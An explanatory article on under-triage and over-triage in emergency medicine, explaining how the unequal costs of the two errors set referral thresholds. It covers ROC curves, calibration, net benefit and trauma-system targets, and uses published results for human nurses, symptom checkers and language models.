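# Under-triage and over-triage by AI: unequal error costs and how to train models for them

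## What are under-triage and over-triage, and why are they not equally bad?

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, before diagnosis. Emergency services do it because more people arrive than staff can see at once. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports more than 143 million visits to American emergency departments in 2018.

In a hospital, a nurse near the entrance usually does the sorting, and on an ambulance line a dispatcher does it. People in England who ring the NHS 111 phone line reach a call handler who is specially trained but not a clinician, and who uses software that checks for life-threatening problems first. That software handles over 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Some triage now happens with no professional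 involved. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reported OpenAI's January 2026 figure that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, and some of those questions amount to "do I need to go in?"

A triage nurse has only the patient's complaint, appearance, pulse and blood pressure, and perhaps a list of medicines. The nurse has no blood results or scans yet, and can't know how the patient's condition will change over the next few hours. A phone handler or a chatbot has even less information, because nobody has measured the patient's pulse or blood pressure.

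### The scales

Most American emergency departments (94%, by the Emergency Nurses Association's count) use the Emergency Severity Index, or ESI, which has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. The nurse works through up to four questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. The second is whether the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will use. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, and a tablet counts as none. Last, the nurse checks the vital signs and considers moving the patient to a more urgent level, for instance if an adult's heart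 rate is above 100.

Levels 1 and 2 are judgements about danger, while levels 3 to 5 are mostly forecasts of workload, so a mistake between levels 4 and 5 may have very little to do with anyone's safety.

The ESI sets no waiting times, but other scales do. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) reports that Hong Kong's five triage categories have target waiting times of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes.

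None of this suits a chatbot, whose user is at home and not in a queue. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 914 test cases for language models, uses a four-level advice scale that Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced. Level A means monitor at home, B means see a doctor within weeks, C means see one within 24–48 hours, and D means go to the emergency department now. The letters run from least to most urgent, the opposite of the ESI's numbers.

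### Two errors, and how to measure them

Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage means rating them as more urgent. Either can happen at any step of a scale, but the arithmetic is easier with a single dividing line between emergencies and everyone else. Researchers commonly draw that line between levels 2 and 3 on the ESI. The natural place for it on the advice scale is between C and D.

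Two rates then describe what a system does. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that it sends to emergency care. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-emergencies that it sends there too. (Medical papers usually report specificity, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate.) Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 50 of them have an emergency. Here are three invented systems:

| System | Emergencies sent in (of 50) | Emergencies missed | Others sent in (of 950) | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
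| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refers nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Reluctant | 30 | 20 | 19 | 60% | 2% | 96.1% |
| Cautious | 45 | 5 | 190 | 90% | 20% | 80.5% |

The system that never refers anyone is right 95% of the time, but it is useless because it misses every emergency. The cautious system misses only five emergencies, yet it has the lowest accuracy. Accuracy counts a missed emergency and a needless trip as one mistake each, so when emergencies are rare, the score depends mostly on the number of needless trips.

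Accuracy also doesn't show whether a system tends to be too urgent or not urgent enough. Linzmayer and colleagues found that two models had similar accuracy on the 527 AcuityBench cases with one clearly right level: Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that level 79.3% of the time and GPT-5-mini 78.0%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was too urgent in 18.2% of cases and not urgent enough in 2.5%, while GPT-5-mini was too urgent in 5.5% and not urgent enough in 16.5%.

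Symptom checkers are apps that ask about symptoms and then advise where to go. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* compares apps from 2015 and 2020 on the same 45 written cases. Median accuracy fell only slightly, from 59.1% to 55.8%, but accuracy alone does not show that the errors shifted toward under-triage. The ratio of over-triage errors to under-triage errors fell from 2.82:1 to 1.11:1, and the 2020 apps missed more than 40% of emergencies.

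The reluctant and cautious rows of the table could come from the same model. If the model estimates each person's probability of having an emergency and the service refers everyone above a threshold, a high threshold gives the reluctant row and a lower one gives the cautious row. Each pair of sensitivity and false-alarm rate is an operating point, and the ROC curve joins the operating points for every possible threshold. The area under that curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen emergency patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without an emergency (with ties counting as half). Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Straight lines through the table's two operating points give about 0.90.

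AUROC measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks people by risk. It doesn't depend on the threshold a service uses, so it can't show whether the service under-triages or over-triages more often. It also doesn't measure calibration, meaning whether about 20% of the people given a 20% risk turn out to have an emergency. Halving every probability leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but people with a 20% risk are now given 10%. Calibration matters because the sensible threshold is itself a probability, and it depends on how much worse one error is than the other.

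Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, found both problems in 418,025 emergency stays at one American hospital. The outcome was death in hospital or intensive care within 24 hours. The ESI levels nurses assigned ranked the oldest patients less well, with an AUROC of 0.754 for those aged 80 and over, compared with 0.818 for those aged 18 to 64. The oldest patients also had 1.96 times the risk of younger adults at the same ESI level. The guidance paper *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends that evaluators focus on discrimination, calibration and clinical utility (whether decisions get better on average), and notes that researchers report calibration less often than discrimination.

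### Why the costs differ

Under-triage risks late recognition of a life-threatening illness, and sometimes a preventable death. Wong and Wong note that over-triage draws scarce staff and beds towards people who need them less and adds to crowding, which is itself harmful. The two errors differ partly in who bears the harm and partly in whether it can be undone. The harm from a missed emergency falls on one person and may be permanent, whereas staff often discover a false alarm quickly. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, point out that staff can move a patient back down the queue after a simple test such as an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity).

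The harm from an under-triage error also depends on the setting, and is probably greater at home than in a waiting room. A patient whom a nurse under-triages is still in the building and will eventually see a doctor, but someone whom a chatbot wrongly advises to stay at home will be reassessed only if they seek further help.

Researchers sometimes set a stricter limit on under-triage than on over-triage before they test a system. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* set limits of 5% under-triage among urgent cases and 30% over-triage among less urgent ones, and required the upper end of each rate's confidence interval to fall below its limit. The system under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent cases (6.9%) and over-triaged 40 of 364 less urgent ones (11.0%), so it failed the under-triage test and passed the over-triage test, even though its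 under-triage rate was lower.

### How often nurses make each error

Counting triage errors requires deciding which level was correct for each patient. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, judged each triage level by what later happened to the patient. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses sorted treatments into four tiers by how critical they were, and wrote rules that a computer could apply to hospital records. For example, a level 3 patient counts as under-triaged if they received anything in the top two tiers, which include mechanical ventilation and admission to intensive care within an hour of arrival. They count as over-triaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. In a check of 200 records, clinicians who couldn't see the computer's classifications agreed with them 96% of the time.

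The team applied these rules to 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, or nearly nine over-triages for every under-triage.

The 3.3% is a share of all patients, most of whom were never in danger. Among patients who turned out to need a treatment from the top two tiers, nurses had put only 65.9% in level 1 or 2. They missed about a third of the critically ill, including some patients with septic shock, whom they put in level 3, and some with strokes that needed clot-dissolving drugs, whom they put in level 4. With the same cutoff, the false-alarm rate was 16.6%. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients.

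Some of these errors are hardly the nurse's fault. The rules rely on information that nobody had when the patient arrived, so a patient who got worse unexpectedly in the waiting room can count as under-triaged. Sax and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of the under-triage may matter less clinically. The over-triage count, by contrast, can be too low, because it depends on what doctors chose to order. If a doctor adds a blood test and a scan for reassurance, an over-triaged patient can be counted as correctly triaged.

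Estimates of triage accuracy vary with the reference standard. Wandl and colleagues pooled 27 studies of the ESI, covering 510,777 patients, and used death within a short time or admission to intensive care as the standard. Sensitivity was about 82% for both, with false-alarm rates of roughly 30% and 18%, respectively. That sensitivity is well above 65.9%, but it still means that triage missed nearly a fifth of critically ill patients. Sibilio, Van Grootven and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, cite overall error rates from 14.5% to 33% and note that the field has no agreed way to measure triage accuracy. Any claim that an AI system beats nurses therefore depends on which of these baselines it uses.

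*Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025) examined 5,929 patients from the same hospitals and years who had one of three diagnoses: a type of bleeding around the brain (subarachnoid haemorrhage), a tear in the body's main artery (aortic dissection), or a major heart attack. By the 2023 rules, nurses had under-triaged 36.7% of them. These conditions are hard to spot. Fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta had chest pain among their main complaints, and fewer than half of those with a brain bleed had headache.

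The delays depended heavily on the condition. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 46.1 minutes for a scan order, compared with 37.2 minutes for correctly triaged patients. They waited 48.3 minutes for an order for a drug to slow the heart, compared with 30.7, and spent about an hour longer in the department before moving to definitive care. For under-triaged patients with a brain bleed, the scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter, but the order for blood pressure medicine came 33.3 minutes later. For heart attacks the differences were under a minute, probably because these hospitals give a rapid ECG to anyone who might be having one, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on the triage level.

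That last result suggests that a good safety net can make under-triage much less harmful. The study did not measure deaths or disability, though, so it shows delay, and any harm has to be inferred. Sax and colleagues also warn that ensuring nobody with a possible brain bleed or torn aorta is under-triaged would overwhelm emergency departments.

### Three kinds of AI

People use "AI triage" to mean three different things. One is risk models trained on hospital records. These use the information the nurse has when the patient arrives, sometimes with the patient's history, to estimate the probability of an outcome such as admission to intensive care or death. Sax and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, cite several that identified high-risk patients with higher sensitivity than the ESI, though they want more evidence on what happens to patients once hospitals use these models.

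Symptom checkers are apps and websites for the public. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that many checkers run on hand-written rules, while others advertise AI without explaining it. The checkers' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, depending on the app and the test.

General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, take and produce free text and were not built specifically for triage. In the same review, they scored between 57.8% and 76.0%, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople with no tool. They recognised 66.7% of emergencies, about the same as laypeople, but only 10.8% of the cases where self-care was enough. These models were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier and were tested mostly on textbook-style cases. Newer models do better. Claude Opus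 4.7 chose the right level in 85.3% of the clear cases in AcuityBench, which is a different and larger set.

Wong and Wong gave DeepSeek-V3 nurses' notes from 236 real emergency visits. Measured against senior nurses, the model over-triaged 28.8% of the visits and under-triaged 1.7%. When it also had the local guidelines and similar past cases, those rates fell to 12.7% and 1.3%.

The balance between the two errors is set differently in each kind of system. A hospital using a risk model can see the probability and change the threshold. In a rule-based symptom checker, the rules determine how cautious the system is, and the people who wrote them can change them. A chatbot usually gives only advice, without a probability, and its trade-off between the errors results from its training and prompt, often without anyone having chosen it.

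## How does the relative cost of two errors set the decision rule?

A service can choose its own balance between under-triage and over-triage by deciding how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary emergency referral. This number is the cost ratio. With a ratio of 10, missing one emergency is as bad as sending ten people to hospital unnecessarily. The ratio determines the threshold probability of an emergency above which the service should send a patient to hospital.

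### From the cost ratio to a threshold

Suppose a patient has probability p of having an emergency. Let C_FN be the cost of missing an emergency (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive). Keeping the patient at home goes wrong only if there is an emergency, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral goes wrong only if there isn't one, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Referral is therefore cheaper when

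(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

and solving this for p gives the rule:

refer if p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed emergency costs 10 times as much as a needless trip, the threshold for referral is 1/11, or about 9%. If eleven patients each have a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, referring all of them causes ten needless trips on average, at a total cost of 10. Keeping all of them at home misses one emergency on average, which also costs 10. A cost ratio of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, 5 gives 17%, and 100 gives 1%.

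People who can't say how many times worse one error is than the other can often say how many patients they would test to find one case. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, imagine a urologist who would biopsy at most ten men to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That urologist accepts nine needless biopsies per cancer found, which means treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy and doing a biopsy when the risk is at least 10%.

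The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer brought this rule into medicine in 1975. They considered a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Their model assumes a single possible illness with a well-defined, effective treatment, as Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi note in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*. Triage rarely meets these assumptions.

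*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the threshold for machine learning from the principle that a system should pick the option with the lowest expected cost. Acting on the less likely possibility can therefore be right. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large credit card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. Developers can build the costs into training, but Elkan recommends estimating the probabilities first and applying the costs afterwards, which also lets a service change its threshold without retraining the model.

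Both costs in the formula are differences. C_FN is how much worse off a patient with an emergency is at home than in hospital, so an emergency that no hospital could treat has a low C_FN, however terrible it is. Elkan uses a public dataset of German loan applicants to show how easily people get this wrong. Its published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing a good customer, and 0 for either correct decision. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so refusal should have the same cost in both cases.

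The same mistake is easy to make in triage. Suppose an emergency visit costs 1 unit for anyone who makes it, and an emergency left at home does 3 units of avoidable harm. A visit is worthwhile when 3p > 1, so the threshold is one third. Someone who enters 3 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm gets one quarter, because they forget that the visit also costs 1 unit in a true emergency. The correct C_FN is 3 − 1 = 2. At a ratio of 100, the mistake would barely change the threshold.

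The right threshold also depends on which outcome the probability refers to. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that the classic formula counts outcomes twice when doctors define a disease by the very event that treatment should prevent, such as a new blood clot. The paper instead sets a threshold on the risk of the event itself, equal to the harm of treatment divided by the fraction of events that treatment prevents. This matters for hospital risk models, which often predict death or intensive care. If a visit does as much harm as a 0.1% risk of death, and emergency care prevents half the deaths, the threshold is a 0.2% risk of death. A service that applied a 9% threshold to the predicted risk of death would leave many very sick people at home.

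### Two systems and 1,000 patients

Suppose 1,000 people contact a service and 50 of them have an emergency. System A has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, while System B has 96% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate. The last three columns show the total cost at different cost ratios, in units of one needless referral.

| System | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Cost at 5:1 | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 20:1 |
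| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 95 | 145 | 195 | 295 |
| B | 2 | 190 | 200 | 210 | 230 |
| Refer nobody | 50 | 0 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

B finds eight more emergencies than A but makes 95 more needless referrals, or about 11.9 for each extra emergency. B is therefore the better choice only when the cost ratio of a missed emergency to a needless referral is above about 11.9.

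The choice between A and B depends only on the extra referrals B makes, which include nearly twelve needless ones for each additional emergency found. Someone who would accept up to ten would therefore prefer A, even though B averages only about four needless referrals per emergency. That average is lower because it includes the 40 emergencies that A also finds, with fewer needless referrals for each.

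A service doesn't need to know its exact ratio to choose between the two systems. Near 11.9 they perform almost equally well, so a mistake about the ratio does little harm. A service confident that its ratio is above 20 can choose B.

A single cost ratio doesn't account for differences in severity between emergencies. A missed tear in the aorta is worse than a missed broken wrist, and A's ten misses could be mostly aortic tears or mostly broken wrists. Elkan allows the costs to vary from case to case. In credit card fraud, for example, approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of that payment.

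### More than two levels

On a triage scale with several levels, a two-level error is usually worse than a one-level error. A cost matrix accounts for this by assigning a cost to each combination of the level advised and the level the patient needs. In this invented example, under-triage costs 5 for one level and 20 for two, while over-triage costs 1 for one level and 2 for two. The patient has a 0.52 probability of needing only home care, 0.28 of needing a doctor within 48 hours, and 0.20 of having an emergency.

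| Advice | Cost if home care was enough | Cost if the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours | Cost if it was an emergency | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at home | 0 | 5 | 20 | 5.40 |
| See a doctor within 48 hours | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.52 |
| Go to the emergency department | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.32 |

The expected cost of "stay at home" is 0.28 × 5 + 0.20 × 20 = 5.40, and the other two rows are calculated the same way. The best advice is to go to the emergency department, even though the patient most likely needs only home care and is least likely to have an emergency.

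The margin over the 48-hour advice is small. With this matrix, the emergency department is the better choice whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1/6, the usual threshold for a ratio of 5 to 1. The 20 doesn't affect that comparison, so a designer who raised it to 100 to send more people to the emergency department would only make "stay at home" rarer. To shift patients from the 48-hour appointment to the emergency department, the designer would have to raise the 5 in the middle row, which applies when a patient with an emergency is given the 48-hour advice.

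Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, published a matrix of this kind for Nigerian primary health centres, where the choices are to treat the patient on site, refer today or refer now. The matrix assigns a cost of 20 to treating an emergency on site, 8 to referring it today instead of now, 5 to treating on site a patient who needed referral today, and between 1 and 3 to over-triage. They tested three language models on 200 written cases and report that a different model does best under each of three matrices. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that downgraded 77 of 100 emergencies to "refer today", does best under the matrix that gives over-triage a high cost.

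Their scores don't make sense, though. Under the matrix above, a system that referred all 200 patients immediately would cost 1.20 per patient, lower than the 1.86 they report for the best model, so their rankings are unreliable. The general point doesn't depend on those rankings, since A and B also swap places when the ratio changes.

### The ROC curve as a menu

A and B could be one model at two thresholds. The model's ROC curve shows the operating points available. A service can move along the curve by changing the threshold, but it needs a better model to get above it. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) recommended decision theory for choosing a diagnostic test's cut-off.

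The slope of the curve is the extra share of emergencies caught for each extra share of false alarms. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, show that two operating points have the same expected cost when the slope of the line between them is

(C_FP / C_FN) × (number of non-emergencies / number of emergencies).

On a smooth curve, the best operating point is where the curve has this slope. The curve is steeper to the left of that point and flatter to the right, so catching more emergencies is worth the extra false alarms only up to that point.

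Moving from A to B raises sensitivity by 16 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 10, a slope of 1.6. The required slope is the number of non-emergencies per emergency, here 19, divided by how many times as bad a missed emergency is as a false alarm. If a missed emergency is 10 times as bad, the required slope is 1.9 and the move isn't worth making, but at 20 times as bad the required slope falls to 0.95 and the move is worth making.

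The decision rule depends as much on how common emergencies are as on the costs of the errors. If 200 of the 1,000 patients have an emergency, as might happen in a hospital department, A misses 40 emergencies and makes 80 needless referrals, while B misses 8 and makes 160. B is then the better choice if a missed emergency is more than 2.5 times as bad as a needless referral. On a phone line where only 5 callers in 1,000 have an emergency, it would have to be more than 124 times as bad. An operating point that suits a hospital can therefore be a bad choice for a chatbot, even if a missed emergency is considered equally bad in both settings.

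If under-triage is 10 times as bad as over-triage, the probability threshold is 1/11 in every setting. Only the number of patients above it changes, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate for the patients in that setting.

Some common ways of picking a cut-off imply a cost ratio that nobody chose. Researchers often pick the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. At that cut-off the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which implies that a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a false alarm when 5% of patients have an emergency, and 4 times as bad when 20% do. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) tried this method in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, using records of 4,658 people from the Framingham Heart Study, 30% of whom died of coronary heart disease within 30 years. The Youden cut-off was a risk of 30.6%. For a doctor whose own threshold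 was much higher or lower, the resulting yes-or-no test did worse than treating everyone or treating nobody.

Some systems are never the best choice, whatever the cost ratio. A system with 84% sensitivity and an 18% false-alarm rate would miss 8 of the 50 emergencies and make 171 needless referrals. A has a lower total cost than this system at any ratio below 38, and B does at any ratio above 3.2, so at least one of them is always better. Provost and Fawcett's method is to draw the tightest convex boundary around all the available operating points and discard those below it.

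### When the probabilities are wrong

A threshold of 1/11 applies the service's intended cost ratio of 10 to 1 only if patients with a stated risk of 1/11 really have that risk. If a model halves every probability, a patient it puts at 1/11 has a real risk of 2/11, and the service is in effect using a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If the model doubled every probability near the threshold, the effective ratio would be 21 to 1.

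A change of population can cause much larger distortions. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that developers often train medical models on data in which the condition is much more common than in practice. They and Elkan both correct for this by multiplying the model's odds of an emergency by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. If half the training cases were emergencies but only 5% of patients in practice have one, the odds are divided by 19. At an error-cost ratio of 10 to 1, the threshold on the model's raw output is then about 66%, so a service that left it at 9% would refer far too many people. The correction assumes that emergencies look alike in both populations, and that non-emergencies do too, which is doubtful if the training data came from ambulance arrivals and the users are typing at home.

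Van Calster and Vickers, in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulations to find out when miscalibration makes a model worse than no model. Miscalibration always reduced the value of decisions, but less so for models that ranked patients well. Overestimating risk could make a model worse than referring nobody when the threshold was above the event rate, and underestimating risk could make it worse than referring everyone when the threshold was below the event rate. For a service where 5% of callers have an emergency, overestimation is the danger if a missed emergency is considered 10 times as bad as an unnecessary referral (a 9% threshold), and underestimation is the danger if it is considered 50 times as bad (a 2% threshold).

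They also describe a real model that predicts whether tissue left after chemotherapy for testicular cancer is benign. They built it on 150 Norwegian patients and tested it on 315 from Indiana, where its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and its probabilities were too extreme. At thresholds up to 15% and between 65% and 90%, using the model was worse than making the same decision for every patient, but recalibrating it fixed this.

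Flores and colleagues point out that a model is calibrated well enough for a single threshold if the patients it scores above the threshold have a true risk above it and those it scores below have a true risk below it. A model that confuses a 60% risk with a 90% risk can still make every decision correctly at a 9% threshold.

A practical shortcut is therefore to choose the threshold from cases whose answers are known. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this with written triage cases in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. The language models ranked the cases very well, but most of them gave poorly calibrated probabilities. For each model, the team picked the threshold with the lowest total cost at the desired ratio of error costs, using physicians' judgements as the correct answers. A service aiming for a 9% threshold might end up with 30%, but the threshold only has to separate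 the right patients. The service would need to repeat the exercise whenever the model or its users changed.

### Comparing systems with net benefit

Total cost ranks systems correctly, but the figures are hard to interpret. *Decision curve analysis* (2006), by Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin, introduced a version that many medical researchers now use, called net benefit:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t),

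where N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. The last term, t / (1 − t), is 1 divided by the cost ratio, so at 10 to 1 each false alarm cancels a tenth of an emergency found. At that ratio, A's net benefit per 1,000 patients is 40 − 95/10 = 30.5, and B's is 48 − 190/10 = 29. A is worth as much as a system that finds 30.5 emergencies and raises no false alarms at all. At 20 to 1 the order reverses, with 35.25 for A and 38.5 for B.

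Net benefit shows whether a system is worth using at all, because it can be compared with referring nobody, which always has a net benefit of zero, and with referring everyone, which is also easy to calculate. Vickers and colleagues illustrate this with 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. A new blood marker flags 72 men, including 22 of the 25, which gives it a sensitivity of 88%. At a ratio of 9 to 1, biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 16.7 per 100 men and following the marker has 16.4, so the men would do slightly better if doctors biopsied them all. At a threshold of 20%, which is a ratio of 4 to 1, following the marker has the higher net benefit.

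Since people disagree about the ratio of error costs, researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. If one system is best at every threshold a reasonable person might choose, the disagreement doesn't affect which system to use. Net benefit can't exceed the share of patients who have the condition, so scores from different populations aren't comparable. A net benefit of 30 per 1,000 is good if 50 of every 1,000 patients have an emergency, but poor if 200 do.

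### A better model or a moved threshold?

Moving from A to B reduces missed emergencies but increases needless referrals. A model with better discrimination can reduce both. One with B's 96% sensitivity and A's 10% false-alarm rate would miss 2 emergencies and make 95 needless referrals. Because it would make no more of either error than A or B, its total error cost would be lower than theirs at every cost ratio.

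A developer who reports that a new version catches more emergencies has shown very little without the false-alarm rate, because even random referrals raise sensitivity. If the service using A also referred one in nine of the patients A had not flagged, chosen at random, sensitivity would rise from 80% to about 82% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20%. The informative comparison is sensitivity at the same false-alarm rate, or net benefit at the same cost ratio. AUROC is a weaker guide because two ROC curves can cross, and the model with the larger area may be worse in the part of the curve that a service would use.

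Symptom checkers shifted toward under-triage between 2015 and 2020, but their accuracy barely changed, so the shift looks more like a moved threshold than a loss of skill. Adjusting the rules might recover much of the lost sensitivity, but it would also cause more false alarms.

Better discrimination usually requires more information, such as a pulse, an ECG or the answer to another question, and getting it takes time and may carry risks. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) therefore replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats immediately if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between. A more reliable and less risky test is worth doing over a wider range of probabilities. Similar reasoning applies to a chatbot that could ask another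 question or hand the case to a nurse.

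## How much over-triage is acceptable, and who decides?

Trauma care has explicit targets for how much over-triage to accept to avoid under-triage. An ambulance crew with an injured patient can drive to the nearest hospital or to a trauma centre, which has surgeons ready at all hours but may be further away. *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which in-hospital mortality among seriously injured adults was 20% lower at top-level trauma centres than at non-trauma hospitals. It gives the targets as at most 5% under-triage (seriously injured patients taken to a non-trauma hospital) and at most 35% over-triage (patients with lesser injuries taken to a trauma centre).

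*Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* attributes both figures to the American College of Surgeons, which inspects and verifies American trauma centres. The 5% for under-triage is a recommended maximum, while the 35% for over-triage is only a rate that "may be acceptable". The Dutch limit for under-triage is 10%. The College's current rules, in *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022, revised July 2025), require every trauma centre to audit how accurately it calls out its trauma team, including "over and under triage rates", but set no numerical limit. The College released a new edition in October 2026, which takes effect in October 2027.

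Although the trauma profession says it prefers over-triage to under-triage, trauma systems mostly meet the lenient target for over-triage and miss the strict one for under-triage. Newgard and colleagues cite a systematic review that found 14% to 34% under-triage and 12% to 31% over-triage. Under-triage reaches 51% in some studies of children, and non-trauma hospitals treat half of America's seriously injured older adults.

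Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update*, found a more extreme case in Ontario, among 281,268 adults injured between 2009 and 2020. Only 36.5% of the 37,174 severely injured patients went to a trauma centre first, which makes under-triage 63.5%. Over-triage was 12.3%. (Some patients probably made their own way to hospital, and a tenth of Ontarians live too far from a trauma centre for the crew's judgement to matter much.)

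The 12.3% is a share of everyone with a minor injury. Of the patients who came directly to the trauma centre, 52.9% had minor injuries, so the same system meets the 35% limit by the first definition and exceeds it by the second. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* reports 81.1% over-triage and 11.5% under-triage at one hospital. It appears to use the second definition, since it gives 97.3% over-triage for a group of 333 patients of whom nine were severely injured. Anyone who applies the 35% limit to an AI system has to say which definition they mean.

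### What the targets would cost

Ontario's numbers give some idea of the trade-off between the two limits, although the limits don't set a cost ratio. If the province had had exactly 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage, its trauma centres would have received about 21,700 more severely injured patients and about 52,800 more with minor injuries. Almost anyone would accept that average of 2.4 needless arrivals for each severe injury found, though finding the last few would take more needless arrivals per patient.

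Trauma centres have limited room for more patients. Direct arrivals would have risen from 53,870 to about 128,000. *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) estimates that American trauma centres would need 51.5% more capacity just to take the under-triaged patients, not counting any additional over-triaged ones, and concludes that such an increase "appears not feasible".

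Hospitals also don't reliably correct under-triage later. *Severely Injured Trauma Patients Are Undertriaged at Nontrauma Centers* (2025) describes a study by Jacoby Bryce and colleagues of severely injured adults first treated at lower-level or non-trauma hospitals. Those hospitals never transferred 58% of them to a higher-level centre.

When Ontario's ambulance services adopted stricter criteria in 2015, under-triage immediately fell by 15.2%, after adjustment for patient mix. It then rose by 2.4% a year, while over-triage fell by 3.8% a year. Tillmann and colleagues suspect that paramedics went back to judging by instinct as more time passed since their training. Whatever the reason, the balance between the two errors changed without anyone deciding that it should, and only continued measurement could have shown the change.

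### Over-triage after bombings

All of this assumes that over-triage is the safer error. The best-known challenge to that assumption is *Medical Management of Disasters and Mass Casualties From Terrorist Bombings* (2002), by the trauma surgeon Eric Frykberg. He accepts that in normal times, missing nobody requires an over-triage rate of about 50%, which mostly takes extra money and staff time. But he argues that after a bombing, a rush of lightly injured people can make it harder to find the few who are dying.

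He collected data on ten bombings, or groups of bombings, with 1,880 survivors, 294 of them critically injured. Over-triage here means the share of patients sent for immediate care who were not critically injured.

| Bombing | Survivors | Critically injured | Over-triage | Deaths among the critically injured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guildford, 1974 | 64 | 22 | 8% | 0 |
| Craigavon, 1970s | 339 | 113 | 20% | 5 (4%) |
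| Oklahoma City, 1995 | 597 | 52 | 37% | 5 (10%) |
| Tower of London, 1974 | 37 | 10 | 47% | 1 (10%) |
| Buenos Aires, 1994 | 200 | 14 | 56% | 4 (29%) |
| Birmingham, 1974 | 119 | 9 | 57% | 2 (22%) |
| Bologna, 1980 | 218 | 48 | 73.5% | 11 (23%) |
| Cu Chi, Vietnam, 1969 | 34 | 3 | 75% | 1 (33%) |
| Old Bailey, London, 1970s | 160 | 4 | 79% | 1 (25%) |
| Beirut, 1983 | 112 | 19 | 80% | 7 (37%) |

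The correlation between the last two columns is 0.92. Frykberg concludes that over-triage "can result in the loss of potentially salvageable lives". He found no reported under-triage in virtually all of the published bombings, so hardly any of these incidents involved a trade-off between the two errors, and the extra false alarms had no benefit.

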